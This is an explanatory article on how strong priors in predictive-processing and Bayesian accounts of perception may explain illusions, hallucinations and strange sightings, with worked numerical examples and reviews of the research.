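# Strong priors in perception: how expectation may shape what people see, and how far it explains hallucinations and strange sightings

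## Perception as inference

In psychology and neuroscience, a strong prior is an expectation that outweighs sensory evidence and largely determines what a person perceives. The idea is part of predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain perceives by predicting its sensory input and correcting the predictions when they are wrong. Proponents describe ordinary seeing and hearing as a best guess that combines expectation with sensory evidence. If expectation has too much influence on the guess, a person may see or hear something that is not there. Researchers have applied the idea to visual illusions and to the voices that some people with psychosis hear. It might also explain some strange sightings, in which sincere witnesses describe something extraordinary and investigators find an ordinary cause or none.

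### Why a sensory signal is ambiguous

The lens of the eye casts a flat image on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and many different scenes can cast the same image. A lamp one metre wide at 100 metres fills the same angle of view as a lamp ten metres wide at a kilometre. A tilted circle can cast the same outline as an upright ellipse. In *Knowledge in perception and illusion* (1997), the psychologist Richard Gregory noted that retinal images are ambiguous about size, shape and distance, and that the eyes cannot signal some properties that are very important to an animal, such as whether a thing is heavy, hot or poisonous.

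Touch has the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz* quotes an example from Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century German physicist and physiologist. If someone touches a table with two fingers and feels a grain of sand under each, they suppose there are two grains. If they press the same two fingers together with one grain between them, the same two nerves may carry the same sensations, but they suppose there is only one grain. The difference comes from what they know about the position of their fingers.

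Wiese and Metzinger (2017), in *Vanilla PP for Philosophers*, a primer on predictive processing, describe perception as an inverse problem. It is comparatively easy to work out the image from its causes, because the laws of optics determine what image a given object, distance and light source will produce. But different causes can produce the same image, so inferring the cause from the image has no unique answer unless something else narrows the choice.

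### Helmholtz and Gregory

Helmholtz argued that people learn to interpret their sensations through past experience. In his 1878 lecture *The Facts of Perception*, he called sensations signs of their causes rather than images, because an image has to resemble its object in some way. A sign only has to occur reliably when the same object appears under the same conditions. He compared perceiving to understanding one's native language. Children learn what words mean from examples of their use, and as adults they understand the words without effort or any memory of the examples.

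In earlier work Helmholtz had named this process unconscious inference and described it as a logical argument. The major premise is a rule learned from a long series of past experiences, the minor premise is a new sense impression, and the conclusion is the perceived object. The inference is unconscious in the sense that the perceiver need never put the rule into words and has long since forgotten the impressions that formed it. By 1878 Helmholtz had stopped using the phrase, because Schopenhauer and his followers used it for an idea he thought obscure and unjustified, but he kept the account.

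The physiologist Ewald Hering did not accept that perception depends on learned inference. He held that people are born with the disposition to see a single, spatially ordered scene, and that this disposition matures without learning. His objection is mostly about where the rules come from, and a modern theorist can allow that some priors are inherited and others acquired. The American psychologist J. J. Gibson made a deeper objection in the twentieth century. He argued that the light reaching an observer already contains enough information for perception without stored knowledge or inference. Gregory replied that Gibson's view does not make clear how people recognise new things such as telephones, and that Gibson could maintain it only by generally denying the phenomena of illusion.

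Gregory had revived Helmholtz's approach, and his *Seeing as thinking* (1972) presented "an active theory of perception" in the Times Literary Supplement. He put the case more fully in *Perceptions as hypotheses* (1980), an essay that Noe and Thompson (2002) reprinted in *Vision and Mind*. There he compared a perception to the curve a scientist draws through scattered readings on a graph. The curve may touch none of the points, yet the scientist accepts it as the best account of them and uses it to fill the gaps and extend beyond the last reading. The scientist can calculate the curve from the readings alone or start from a view about which curve is likely. Gregory warned that the second method can preserve a false theory by bending the data to fit it. According to the theory of strong priors, expectations can distort perception in much the same way.

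Gregory's best-known example is the hollow mask. People who look into the back of a mask see a normal face that bulges towards them. With both eyes open, they keep seeing it that way until they are within about a metre, when it begins to look hollow. The effect is weaker if the mask is upside down. Gregory took this as knowledge of faces overriding the signals about depth, and he pointed out that the distance at which the appearance changes could be used to measure one against the other.

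### Prior, likelihood, posterior and precision

Modern theorists restate Helmholtz's account in terms of probability. Suppose a woman wakes in the night and sees a tall, dark shape on her bedroom door. It could be a coat or a man.

The prior is what her perceptual system takes to be likely before the signal arrives. A coat hangs on that door most nights and a man has never stood there, so the prior heavily favours the coat. The likelihood is how probable this image would be if a coat were there, and how probable if a man were. In poor light, either could produce it. The posterior is the estimate that results from combining the prior with the signal. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the correct way to combine them, which is to weight each possibility's prior by its likelihood.

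Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose the prior for a man is 1 in 100, and a man would be twice as likely as a coat to produce this image. The posterior for a man is then about 2 in 100. If she has just heard footsteps on the stairs, and this raises the prior to 30 in 100, the posterior rises to about 46 in 100, although the image on her retina hasn't changed. If she turns on the lamp and a coat would be a thousand times more likely than a man to produce the new image, the posterior for a man drops below 1 in 1,000, whether or not she heard footsteps.

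Precision is the reliability that the system assigns to a prior or a signal, measured as one divided by its variance, which is a measure of scatter. If the woman estimated the shape's height many times, her estimates might have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres in daylight and 20 centimetres in the dark. Squaring these gives variances of 25 and 400, so the signal in the dark has one sixteenth of the precision. A prior has a precision too. Someone who has hung up the same coat for years expects its length to fall within a narrow range, so that prior has high precision.

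A strong prior is one with high precision relative to the signal, so the same expectation can dominate at midnight and have almost no effect at noon. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, describe the weighting in these models as zero-sum, meaning that more weight on the prediction leaves less for the evidence. They add that relying on predictions can be useful when the evidence is noisy or the world is stable. A strong prior may therefore give the best estimate available in fog or darkness, so it is not a defect in itself.

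A prior also doesn't have to be a belief that the person would state. Yon and colleagues count patterns of activity in sensory systems as "belief-like" states. *Are mental dysfunctions autonomous from brain dysfunctions?* (2024) says that researchers in the wider literature who write of the brain's "beliefs" mean brain states that encode probabilities, not the opinions we attribute to people. The two can conflict, as when a viewer knows that a mask is hollow and still sees the face bulge. Gregory concluded that perceptual and conceptual knowledge are largely separate. He thought this was because perception has to work in a fraction of a second, and because people whose beliefs determined what they saw would be blind to anything unusual.

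### Three separate claims

Writers on this subject often conflate three claims that need different evidence. According to *Predictive Processing in Sport and Exercise Science* (2026), a review of the field, even the names "Bayesian brain" and "predictive processing" are often used as synonyms.

The most modest claim is that people perceive as if they followed Bayes' rule. If so, their reports should shift towards whatever is likely, and shift further when the signal is poor. An experimenter can test this without knowing how the brain produces these reports.

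A more specific claim is that the brain gets these results by predictive coding. In this algorithm, higher brain regions send down predictions of the activity in lower regions. The lower regions compute the difference between the predicted signal and the one that arrived, called the prediction error, and send it back up. The higher regions adjust their estimate in proportion to the error, and the cycle repeats until little error remains. In the bedroom, the estimate "man" would predict a pale patch where a face should be. The image has no such patch, so an error passes up and the estimate moves towards "coat".

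Wiese and Metzinger explain that theorists find predictive coding attractive because exact Bayesian calculation can be too complex to carry out, and reducing prediction error step by step can approximate it. But reducing prediction error is not the same as Bayesian inference. In *When Can Predictive Brains be Truly Bayesian?*, Blokpoel, Kwisthout and van Rooij (2012) asked whether the common practice of equating them was only loose shorthand for something formally false. Since other algorithms might produce the same judgements, a good fit between people's judgements and Bayes' rule is weak evidence for predictive coding in particular.

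The boldest claim is that conscious experience is the result of this process. *Concurrent perception of competing predictions* (2024) states that the representations in consciousness are perceptual inferences, not sensory inputs. The neuroscientist Anil Seth more carefully separates claims about experience from claims about how perception works. *The predictive embodied mind* (2025) reports that he treats predictive processing as a theory of the mechanisms of perception, and his own "controlled hallucination" view as a further account of what experience is like.

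The step needs separate support because much of the same processing seems to occur without any experience. *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals* (2013) cites evidence that people respond in a Bayes-optimal way even to stimuli they process unconsciously, and notes that theorists have extended predictive coding to spinal reflexes. Wiese and Metzinger likewise expect most of the contents the process generates to be unconscious. Something else must then determine which estimates a person experiences. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (2025) sets out two experiments that directly test a theory of conscious content derived from predictive processing against two rival theories.

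If volunteers in a laboratory press the "yes" button more often when they expect a faint pattern, their behaviour fits the modest claim, but it does not show whether they saw a pattern.

### Illusion, hallucination and misidentification

A percept is what a person consciously sees or hears, as distinct from what they judge or say. An illusion is a percept that misrepresents something that is present. Gregory found the term hard to define, because physics describes a world so unlike its appearance that almost every perception might count as an illusion. He settled on defining illusions as systematic departures from simple measurements, such as those made with a ruler, a clock or a light meter.

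A hallucination is a percept with no corresponding object or stimulus. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* (2022) summarises one current proposal, that hallucinations arise when priors become so precise that they dominate the incoming signal. A misidentification is a wrong judgement about what a thing is, and it may leave the percept unchanged. Someone who mistakes Venus for an aircraft's landing light may see a steady white point accurately and be wrong only about its cause.

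The woman in the bedroom could make any of these errors. If the coat looks to her as if it has a head and shoulders, she has an illusion. If the door is bare and she sees a figure on it, she has a hallucination. If she sees a vague upright shape and concludes that it must be a man, she has misidentified a coat. In the morning she might describe any of the three by saying she saw a man at the door, and a listener could not tell from her words alone which had happened.

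### Where expectation could act

A good deal happens between an event and a witness's account of it, and expectation could act at any of these points:

- where the person looks or directs their attention, and so which signals they receive at all
- what they experience, which is the percept itself
- what they take it to be
- what they remember of it afterwards
- what they say when somebody asks.

Many readers miss the second "the" in "Paris in the the springtime". Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *Surfing Uncertainty*, Andy Clark's book on predictive processing, explains this as prediction overwriting sensation. But a reader whose eyes skipped the second "the", or who saw it and forgot it at once, would also report only one, so it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

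The psychologist Chaz Firestone has pressed this kind of objection hardest. *Cognition does not affect perception* (Firestone and Scholl, 2015) reviewed hundreds of reported effects of beliefs, desires and emotions on vision, and argued that none gives compelling evidence of a change in what people see. One of the experiments behind this argument, described in *Précis of "Cognition does not affect perception"* (Firestone, 2019), tested a report that people who hold a wide rod across the body see openings as narrower. When Firestone falsely told participants that the rod would help them keep their balance, the effect disappeared. The original participants may have guessed the purpose of the study and answered accordingly.

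Another experiment tested a report that thinking about one's unethical actions makes a room look darker. The original participants had rated the room's brightness with a number, but Firestone asked people to match it to grey patches. If the room really looked darker to them, the patches should have looked darker too, and the two distortions should have cancelled out. People still chose darker patches, so the effect could not have come from how the room looked. Memory accounts for other cases. People identify briefly flashed moral words such as "illegal" more accurately than non-moral words such as "limited", but the moral words in that study were also related to one another, and Firestone argued that each could have made the next easier to recognise.

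These arguments have not ended the dispute. The journal printed 34 commentaries alongside the review, including "Hallucinations and mental imagery demonstrate top-down effects on visual perception". Firestone excludes shifts of attention and the influence of surrounding context from his claim, and his view is compatible with a visual system that treats faces as convex whatever the person believes. His arguments are a problem for explanations of strange sightings, because the expectation often begins as something that a person has heard, fears or hopes for. Attributing such a sighting to a strong prior requires showing that the belief changed the percept, and did not merely direct the person's gaze or affect their interpretation, memory or report.

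Signal detection theory can help with that in the laboratory, because it measures how well observers tell signal from noise separately from how readily they say "yes". Outside the laboratory, investigators mostly have the witness's words. The question is at which of these points the evidence shows an effect of expectation, and how large that effect is. Size matters because an expectation that makes a grey patch look slightly lighter would not explain why someone saw an aircraft in an empty sky.

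## The theory of strong priors

A man alone in a quiet house half expects to hear a voice from the next room. On an arbitrary scale, the voice he expects has a loudness of 10, and the signal from his ears corresponds to a loudness of 2. If the prior and the sensory noise both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve of statistics), Bayes' rule reduces to a weighted average:

estimate = (πp × μp + πs × s) / (πp + πs)

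In this formula μp is the expected value, s is the signal, and πp and πs are their precisions. When the precisions are equal, the estimate is halfway between the expected value and the signal, at 6. When the prior is four times as precise as the signal, the estimate is (4 × 10 + 1 × 2) / 5, or 8.4. The man's perceptual system then infers a fairly loud voice, although very little sound has reached his ears.

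A weak signal can have the same effect as a strong prior. If the prior has a precision of 1 and the signal's precision drops to a quarter, the estimate is (10 + 0.5) / 1.25, which is again 8.4. Only the ratio of the precisions affects the estimate, so the two cases differ only in the confidence attached to it. The posterior's precision is the sum of the two precisions, which is 5 with the strong prior and 1.25 with the weak signal. The corresponding standard deviations are about 0.45 and 0.89. An experimenter who asks the man only how loud the voice was can't tell whether his prior was strong or the signal was weak. She would also need to know how sure he is, or how well he hears when he expects nothing in particular.

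Giving a prior heavy weight is a mistake only when the perceptual system treats the prior as more precise than past experience justifies, or the sensory signal as less precise than it is.

### How predictive coding reaches 8.4

The same average can also be written as the expected value plus a precision-weighted prediction error. *Perceptual multistability* (2025) gives this form as the basis of predictive coding. In the example with the strong prior, the error is 2 − 10 = −8 and its weight is one fifth, so the estimate moves down by 1.6.

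A brain would not have to do this division to get the answer. *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning* (Bogacz, 2017) shows how a network of very simple units can reach it through small corrections. The network keeps a running estimate and computes two prediction errors, one between the estimate and the expected value and one between the estimate and the signal. It multiplies each error by its precision, which gives one pull towards the expected value and one towards the signal. It then adds the two pulls, moves the estimate by a small fraction of the sum (the step size), and repeats. With precisions of 4 and 1 and a step size of 0.1, the first four rounds go as follows.

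| Estimate | Pull towards the prior | Pull towards the signal | Sum | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 × (10 − 10) = 0 | 1 × (2 − 10) = −8 | −8 | 9.2 |
| 9.2 | 4 × (10 − 9.2) = 3.2 | 1 × (2 − 9.2) = −7.2 | −4 | 8.8 |
| 8.8 | 4 × (10 − 8.8) = 4.8 | 1 × (2 − 8.8) = −6.8 | −2 | 8.6 |
| 8.6 | 4 × (10 − 8.6) = 5.6 | 1 × (2 − 8.6) = −6.6 | −1 | 8.5 |

Each round halves the remaining distance to 8.4, where the estimate stops moving because the pulls of 6.4 and −6.4 cancel. The signal still differs from the estimate by 6.4, so a strong prior outweighs the prediction error without removing it.

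With the weak signal, the network reaches the same 8.4 more slowly. If the step size stays at 0.1, the estimate has only reached about 9.5 after three rounds. The difference in speed might in principle help to tell the two cases apart, but the modeller chooses the step size, so slow settling alone proves little.

The simple average also assumes that the signal rises in proportion to the thing estimated. In Bogacz's example, an animal judges the size of a piece of food from the light it reflects, which increases with the square of the size. The animal expects a size of 3 and receives a light intensity of 2, and the prior and the signal both have a variance of 1. The estimate is about 1.6, close to the 1.4 calculated from the light alone, because food of size 3 should have reflected an intensity of 9. So a prior as precise as the signal can still have little effect on the estimate if the signal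 would have been very different had the prior been right.

### Levels and gain

Bogacz extends the model by stacking such networks in levels, similar to how the sensory areas of the cortex are organised. Lower areas infer simple features such as edges, and higher areas infer more complex ones from them. Each level's estimate is the signal for the level above, and its prediction is the prior for the level below. In the quiet house, one level might estimate pitch and loudness, a higher one syllables, and one higher still whether anybody is speaking.

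Every level has its own precisions, so one person can have a strong prior at one level and a weak one at another. *Influence of Prior Beliefs on Perception in Early Psychosis* reports such differences between perceptual and cognitive priors. So a claim that someone "has strong priors" is incomplete unless it specifies what those priors are about.

Rao and Ballard's original model of the visual cortex did not include precision, as the review *Predictive Coding* (2021) points out. In later versions of the theory, precision works as a gain, like the volume control on an amplifier, so raising the precision of an error makes the same error move the estimate further. Hohwy and Seth (2020), in *Predictive processing as a systematic basis for identifying the neural correlates*, equate this control with attention and compare it to the way a scientist learns which measurements to trust.

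Rorot (2021), in *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, describes how the philosopher Jakob Hohwy uses the idea to explain change blindness. People see a picture of an aeroplane, then a second version with mud splashes covering the scene and an engine missing. The splashes are a large, abrupt change, so the system assigns them high precision. It also has a strong prior that the picture underneath has stayed the same. The missing engine can gain enough precision for the person to notice it only after the system has accounted for the splashes.

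The system also has to estimate precision, and its estimate can be wrong. According to *Predictive Coding*, evolution may have fixed some precisions, while others can change with learning until the assumed variance at each level matches the average variance of its prediction errors. A level that has received a lot of noise will come to treat its input as unreliable.

### Routes to a hallucination

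Corlett, Horga and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations and Strong Priors*, argue that overly precise priors can produce hallucinations. If the house is completely silent, the signal is 0, and a prior four times as precise as the signal gives an estimate of 8. For the man to perceive the voice at 9.9, almost its full expected loudness, the prior would have to be 99 times as precise. The philosopher Andy Clark gives an everyday example in *Perception As Controlled Hallucination* (2019). People who always carry a phone sometimes feel it vibrate when it hasn't, or when it isn't even in their pocket. Clark suggests that their expectation makes them perceive ordinary bodily noise as a ringing phone, especially if they are slightly anxious.

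A hallucination could also begin with a poor signal. Some people who lose their sight develop Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which they see complex things that are not there but have no other psychiatric symptoms. Powers, Angelos and colleagues (2024), in *A computational account of the development and evolution of psychotic symptoms*, propose that losing vision reduces the signal relative to noise, so priors count for more. These priors may have been ordinary before the person lost their sight.

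Powers and colleagues also propose that in psychosis a noisy signal comes first and leads to strong priors over time. In their model, overexcitable cortex sends noise up the hierarchy, where it acts as a stream of unexplained prediction errors and encourages delusions. The brain gradually learns that its senses are unreliable and relies more on what it already expects, which makes hallucinations more likely. If they are right, the strong priors measured in people with an established illness may be an adaptation to an earlier fault. Testing this would require following people from before their first symptoms.

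A strong prior also slows its own correction, because the system learns from estimates that the prior has already distorted. In Bogacz's model, the expected value drifts towards the average of past estimates. Suppose the house stays quiet, with a signal of 2 every evening, and the man's expectation moves each time to his latest estimate. With the precisions held at 4 and 1, his expected loudness falls from 10 to 8.4, then to 7.1 and 6.1, and after ten evenings it is below 3. The expectation still approaches the true signal, so a hallucination that lasts for years needs some further explanation.

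A strong prior may persist because the person learns too slowly. *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* treats a strong prior as equivalent to a low learning rate, since an observer who learns slowly keeps an expectation despite contrary evidence. An observer who started with a biased expectation but learned normally would lose the bias during a task, which does not fit the data from patients. However, models with slow learning did not meet the researchers' criteria for choosing mechanisms to study further, so slow learning alone may not be enough. Behaviour could also protect the prior. For example, a man who leaves the house whenever he thinks he hears a voice will rarely get the chance to find out that the house is quiet. In predictive processing, people can reduce prediction error by acting on the world as well as by revising their estimates. Hohwy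 and Seth compare the less creditable kind of action to a scientist repeating an experiment with slight variations until it gives the desired result.

All these explanations give the prior too much influence relative to the signal. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* also describes the opposite proposal, in which people hear voices because their priors are too weak. Normally the brain turns down the signals from a person's own inner speech. If it doesn't, these signals may be precise enough to overcome the expectation of silence. If the expected loudness is 0 and the inner-speech signal is 10 and four times as precise as the prior, the estimate is 8, the same as for the over-precise prior in a silent house.

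*Computational Mechanism for the Effect of Psychosis Community Treatment* suggests that the dispute between strong and weak priors will disappear once researchers specify which level of the hierarchy and which stage of the illness they mean. That may well be true, but if strong and weak priors can both cause someone to hear a voice, hearing one is no evidence for strong priors. Researchers have to measure the precisions separately, or critics can object that such models can fit anything.

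### Circular inference

The French researchers Renaud Jardri and Sophie Denève have proposed a different fault, circular inference, in which the system counts the same information more than once. In the accounts above, the system combines the prior and the signal only once, but may give one of them the wrong weight.

Jardri, Duverne and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental evidence for circular inference in schizophrenia*, trace the problem to the brain's wiring. Most of the brain's long-range connections are excitatory, so a prediction sent down to a sensory area can raise activity there and travel back up as if it were new evidence. They call this a descending loop and say it makes us "see what we expect". In an ascending loop, sensory evidence travels up, returns as a prediction and is treated as prior knowledge, so we "expect what we see". Inhibition normally cancels these returning signals.

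Suppose the man's prior odds that someone is speaking are 2 to 1, and the sound reaching him is equally likely whether or not someone is. The correct posterior odds are still 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent. If the prediction comes back twice and the system counts it as evidence both times, the odds become 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, and the probability rises to 89 per cent, although he has learned nothing new. An expectation that starts out weak can therefore dominate, whereas on the usual account it would have to be precise already.

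Circular inference also uses a different algorithm from predictive coding. In predictive coding, descending predictions suppress the signals they explain. *Hallucinations Under Psychedelics and in the Schizophrenia Spectrum* describes circular inference as a breakdown in belief propagation, a related scheme in which sensory inputs themselves update the estimate and predictions excite lower levels.

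To test their model, Jardri and colleagues asked 25 patients with schizophrenia and 25 comparison participants to judge which of two lakes a fisherman's red fish had come from. Two baskets of different sizes first showed which lake the fisherman preferred, and this served as the prior. Then the lakes appeared with different proportions of red and black fish, which served as the sensory evidence. Participants marked their answer on a scale from certainty about one lake to certainty about the other.

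A model that only adjusts the trust placed in each source can discount evidence but never exaggerate it. The participants' confidence often rose more steeply than the evidence warranted, as it would if they had counted the same evidence repeatedly. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, circular inference scored 1,220, the adjustable-trust model 5,293 and plain Bayes 8,464. Circular inference also fitted the comparison group better than the adjustable-trust model did, so some circularity may be normal. *A functional theory of bistable perception based on dynamical circular inference* (Leptourgos, Bouttier and colleagues, 2020) has since used circular inference to explain why ambiguous pictures flip between two appearances.

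The fish experiment is only indirect evidence about hallucinations, because the participants reasoned about probabilities rather than interpreting ambiguous sights or sounds. The patients differed from the others mainly in overcounting the evidence in front of them, so the result did not point to an excess of expectation. *Hallucinations Under Psychedelics and in the Schizophrenia Spectrum* accordingly links the voices of schizophrenia to ascending loops. It links the multisensory experiences that some psychedelic drugs cause to descending loops, but describes that second link as purely theoretical.

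### From the estimate to experience

Theorists disagree about how an estimate such as 8.4 becomes something the man hears.

Hohwy proposes that people consciously perceive whichever hypothesis has the highest posterior probability overall. His main example is binocular rivalry. If one eye receives a picture of a face and the other a picture of a house, people usually see the face for a while, then the house, and so on. Rorot explains that on Hohwy's account, each hypothesis leaves the other eye's input unexplained, and the remaining prediction error eventually causes a switch. A strong prior that a face and a house cannot occupy the same place rules out a blend. Hohwy adds that a conscious hypothesis must be fairly precise as well as accurate. Rorot notes that the account covers which information is available for thought and report, not what underlies the felt quality of experience.

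Clark holds that perceptual experience combines sensory evidence with predictions, each weighted by the confidence placed in it. He calls perception controlled hallucination because expectations contribute most to it, though he sometimes prefers to call hallucination "a kind of uncontrolled perception". He does not think the theory leaves out a further ingredient, such as the redness of a sunset considered apart from all this processing. He thinks the remaining task is to explain why people are so convinced that there is one.

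In *Being You* (2021), Seth explains the phrase "controlled hallucination", which he first heard from the psychologist Chris Frith. To the exchange of predictions and errors he adds the claim he considers most important, that the content of the top-down predictions, rather than the bottom-up signals, determines what a person experiences. In Scientific American's *The Neuroscience of Reality*, he says hallucination occurs when sensory signals no longer keep the predictions tied to their causes. He still holds that the world is real. A bus is solid and can kill a pedestrian, and only the way it looks is a controlled hallucination.

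In Seth's view, the sensory signal revises the prediction, so people don't always see what they expected to see. The prediction in the worked example starts at 10 and ends at 8.4, and with a precise signal it would have ended near 2. Once the process settles, the top-down prediction represents the posterior, so Seth's view and Hohwy's are closer than they sound.

The technical literature doesn't always separate this claim from the algorithm. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017), a mathematical review, introduces predictive coding as the proposal that top-down signals determine "perceptual content". This phrase could mean the content of a conscious percept or only the content of an estimate, and the equations are the same either way.

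Marvan and Havlík, in *Is predictive processing a theory of perceptual consciousness?*, argue that even the most probable hypothesis can stay unconscious. They cite an experiment by Vetter and colleagues that used two squares flashing in turn at different places, which can look like one square moving back and forth. Participants were better at detecting a target on the path between the squares when its timing fitted the illusory motion. At some of the faster flash rates, this was true even when they saw no motion, so their visual systems had apparently made a successful prediction that never became conscious. Marvan and Havlík also cite people with blindsight, who have damage to the primary visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet can sometimes reach for objects there or avoid them.

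Hohwy could reply that the estimates in blindsight are too imprecise to become conscious. But he would then need to say how much precision is enough, and Marvan and Havlík find no fixed threshold in the theory. People consciously see things in fog, even though those estimates are imprecise too. Marvan and Havlík's example of flash suppression seems to me a weaker objection. In this effect, changing patterns shown to one eye keep a picture shown to the other out of awareness for long periods. Hohwy could answer that the hidden picture lost the competition with the patterns.

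Proponents concede much of this. Hohwy and Seth write that predictive processing is not itself a theory of consciousness. They count this as an advantage, because a general account of the brain can guide the search for the mechanisms of experience without assuming what they are. *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space* adds a higher level that estimates whether the person is perceiving anything at all, separately from what they are perceiving. In that model, the man could have a loudness estimate of 8.4 and still be unaware of any sound.

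The philosopher Evan Thompson rejects the link altogether. In *Reality is not a controlled hallucination*, he argues that perceiving is something a whole animal does in relation to its surroundings, and that locating it in the brain is like locating flight inside a bird's wings. He objects to equating experience with the content of a predictive model, but accepts that the framework can yield testable models of the brain's part in perception. His objection therefore doesn't apply to the weighted average.

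### Why an illusion can survive knowledge

Knowing that a mask is hollow does little to change how it looks, which may seem odd if expectations shape perception. A possible explanation is that the knowledge and the percept can belong to different levels of the hierarchy, and a belief held with complete confidence may still make only weak predictions about depth.

Suppose +10 stands for a face that bulges outwards and −10 for a hollow one. A long-established prior that faces bulge has a precision of 98, and the depth signals from the mask, which indicate −10, have a precision of 1. The estimate is +9.8. Learning that the mask is hollow adds a prediction of −10, also with a precision of 1. The estimate falls to +9.6, a change the viewer would probably not notice. If the viewer moves closer and the precision of the depth signals rises to 200, the estimate drops to about −3.4 and the mask looks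 hollow, as it did to Gregory's viewers at close range.

Marvan and Havlík call such priors stubborn because neither new evidence nor instruction readily changes them. Clark makes a similar point about expectations a person would disown. Pills that patients know to be inert can still relieve symptoms if people in white coats hand them over in the right packaging. He suggests that the setting engages expectations at middle levels, whatever the patient believes.

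Knowledge does sometimes change what people see. Seth describes photographs reduced to black and white blotches, which look meaningless until the viewer has seen the original and then resolve into an object. The original shows where each edge and surface lies, so it can support detailed predictions at low levels. Being told that a mask is hollow provides no such detail. This difference would explain why seeing the original changes perception and being told about the mask doesn't, but only if researchers can establish how precise the predictions are before they see the result.

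Similarly, a belief that strange aircraft are flying over the town predicts very little about the brightness, colour or movement of a particular point of light. Unless experience has tied the belief to a definite appearance, it should change what a person thinks the light is more easily than how the light looks.

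## Illusions fitted by models

Certain patterns, pictures and objects mislead nearly everyone in the same direction. Researchers test the theory on these illusions by proposing a prior, combining it with a noisy signal using Bayes' rule, and checking whether the result matches people's errors. A good match means little if they chose the prior to produce it, so it matters where the prior came from.

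### The slow-motion prior

A faint pattern seems to move more slowly than a bold one travelling at the same speed, which may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, explained this with two assumptions: visual measurements of motion are noisy, and slow movement is more common than fast. Their prior is a bell curve centred on no movement at all. For a single set of moving stripes, their equation reduces to

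estimated speed = v × C² / (C² + k)

Here v is the true speed, C is the contrast on a scale from 0 to 1, and k is the amount of noise relative to the width of the prior. If k is 0.0005, a value invented for this example, the estimated speed is almost exactly right at 50 per cent contrast and 17 per cent too slow at 5 per cent contrast.

The same two assumptions explain why a thin rhombus moving sideways appears to move sideways at high contrast but diagonally at low contrast, while a fat rhombus appears to move sideways at both. Sliding a straight edge along its own length changes nothing in the middle of the edge, so the visual system can measure only the edge's movement at right angles to that length. A rhombus has two pairs of edges, and only the true motion fits both pairs exactly. But in a thin rhombus the pairs are nearly parallel, so a slower, diagonal motion fits them almost as well.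 The small misfit is enough to rule out the diagonal motion at high contrast but not at low contrast, where the prior favours it because it is slower.

Suppose the perpendiculars to the two pairs of edges are 40 and 50 degrees from horizontal. With the same k, the estimated motion is 3.5 degrees off horizontal at 50 per cent contrast and about 41 degrees off at 5 per cent. For a fat rhombus, with perpendiculars at 5 and 85 degrees, the error at 5 per cent contrast is under 2 degrees.

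Weiss and colleagues showed three people faint rhombuses ranging from thin to fat, 100 presentations each, and asked them to indicate the direction of motion with a cursor. The model fitted their answers very well. The researchers set its one free parameter by hand, but no value would have made the model predict more accurate answers for thin rhombuses than for fat ones. They also applied the model to published results on stripes, lines and overlapping gratings, some of them from a single observer. They adjusted the parameter for each experiment but kept it fixed across that experiment's conditions. Earlier explanations had needed different rules for different patterns, so using one model for all of them was a simplification.

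The model does less well on the exact relation between contrast and speed. According to the formula, halving the contrast from 50 to 25 per cent should reduce the pattern's apparent speed by less than 1 per cent, and halving it from 10 to 5 per cent should reduce it by about an eighth. In the experiment that supplied the data, the slowing depended mainly on the ratio between two contrasts and hardly at all on their absolute level. Another team used a separate task to measure how each observer perceived contrast. With those values, the model generally agreed with the data.

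Weiss and colleagues wrote that they had no direct evidence for the slow-motion prior itself. Speed and contrast are related in natural images, and people may have learned that relation rather than a general expectation of slow motion. There is also some evidence that the effect weakens or even reverses at high speeds, which a simple slow-motion prior does not predict.

### Light from above and hollow faces

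A shaded disc that is bright at the top usually looks like a bump, but looks like a dent when turned upside down. Both appearances make sense if the observer assumes that light comes from overhead. Stone, Kerrigan and Porrill, in *Where is the light?*, estimated this prior for each observer separately and found that it differed between people, but was generally biased towards light from above and to the left.

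In *Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior*, Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004) found that active experience with a scene shifts this prior. In *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010) describe a later version of the training. Each observer first judged 192 times whether discs at 24 orientations bulged outwards or inwards. A simple Bayesian model fitted these judgements well and gave the direction from which that person expected light.

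The observers then felt the shapes of the discs with one finger attached to a device that pushed back. The researchers programmed the shapes to match light from 30 degrees to one side of each observer's prior, so some discs that had looked like bumps now felt like dents. When the 11 observers in this group later judged discs by sight alone, their priors had shifted significantly towards the new direction on the first day. Another 10 observers, who saw intermittent three-dimensional views instead of touching the discs, learned about as much.

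It is less certain what the training changed. The 2010 paper reports that the 2004 training also affected how light or dark an untrained surface looked, which suggests that people saw differently and had not just learned what to answer about bumps. But *Distinct processes of lighting priors for lightness and 3-D shape perception* treats the lighting assumptions behind these two judgements as separate. Champion and Adams (2007), in *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior*, found that similar training shifted the light prior when people judged shapes, but not when they searched for an odd disc among others. A change early in visual processing should have affected the search too.

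Retraining also doesn't show how people acquired the prior. According to a research project at the University of Southampton, chickens interpret shading as if light came from above even when raised with light only from below. *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate* therefore treats whether a prior can change and whether it is innate as separate questions. The prior also may not be very strong. Morgenstern, Murray and Harris (2011), in *The human visual system's assumption that light comes from above is weak*, point out that most images contain cues that contradict it, such as slanting shadows.

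The hollow mask illusion is more dramatic, but its usual explanation, a strong prior that faces are convex, is less secure. Champion and Adams also found signs of a general prior that shaded objects are convex, which training could weaken. This prior might explain part of the illusion without any special expectation about faces. Gregory observed that the illusion is weaker when the mask is upside down, which suggests that an expectation about faces also contributes. To find out how much, experimenters would have to measure the face prior independently of the illusion.

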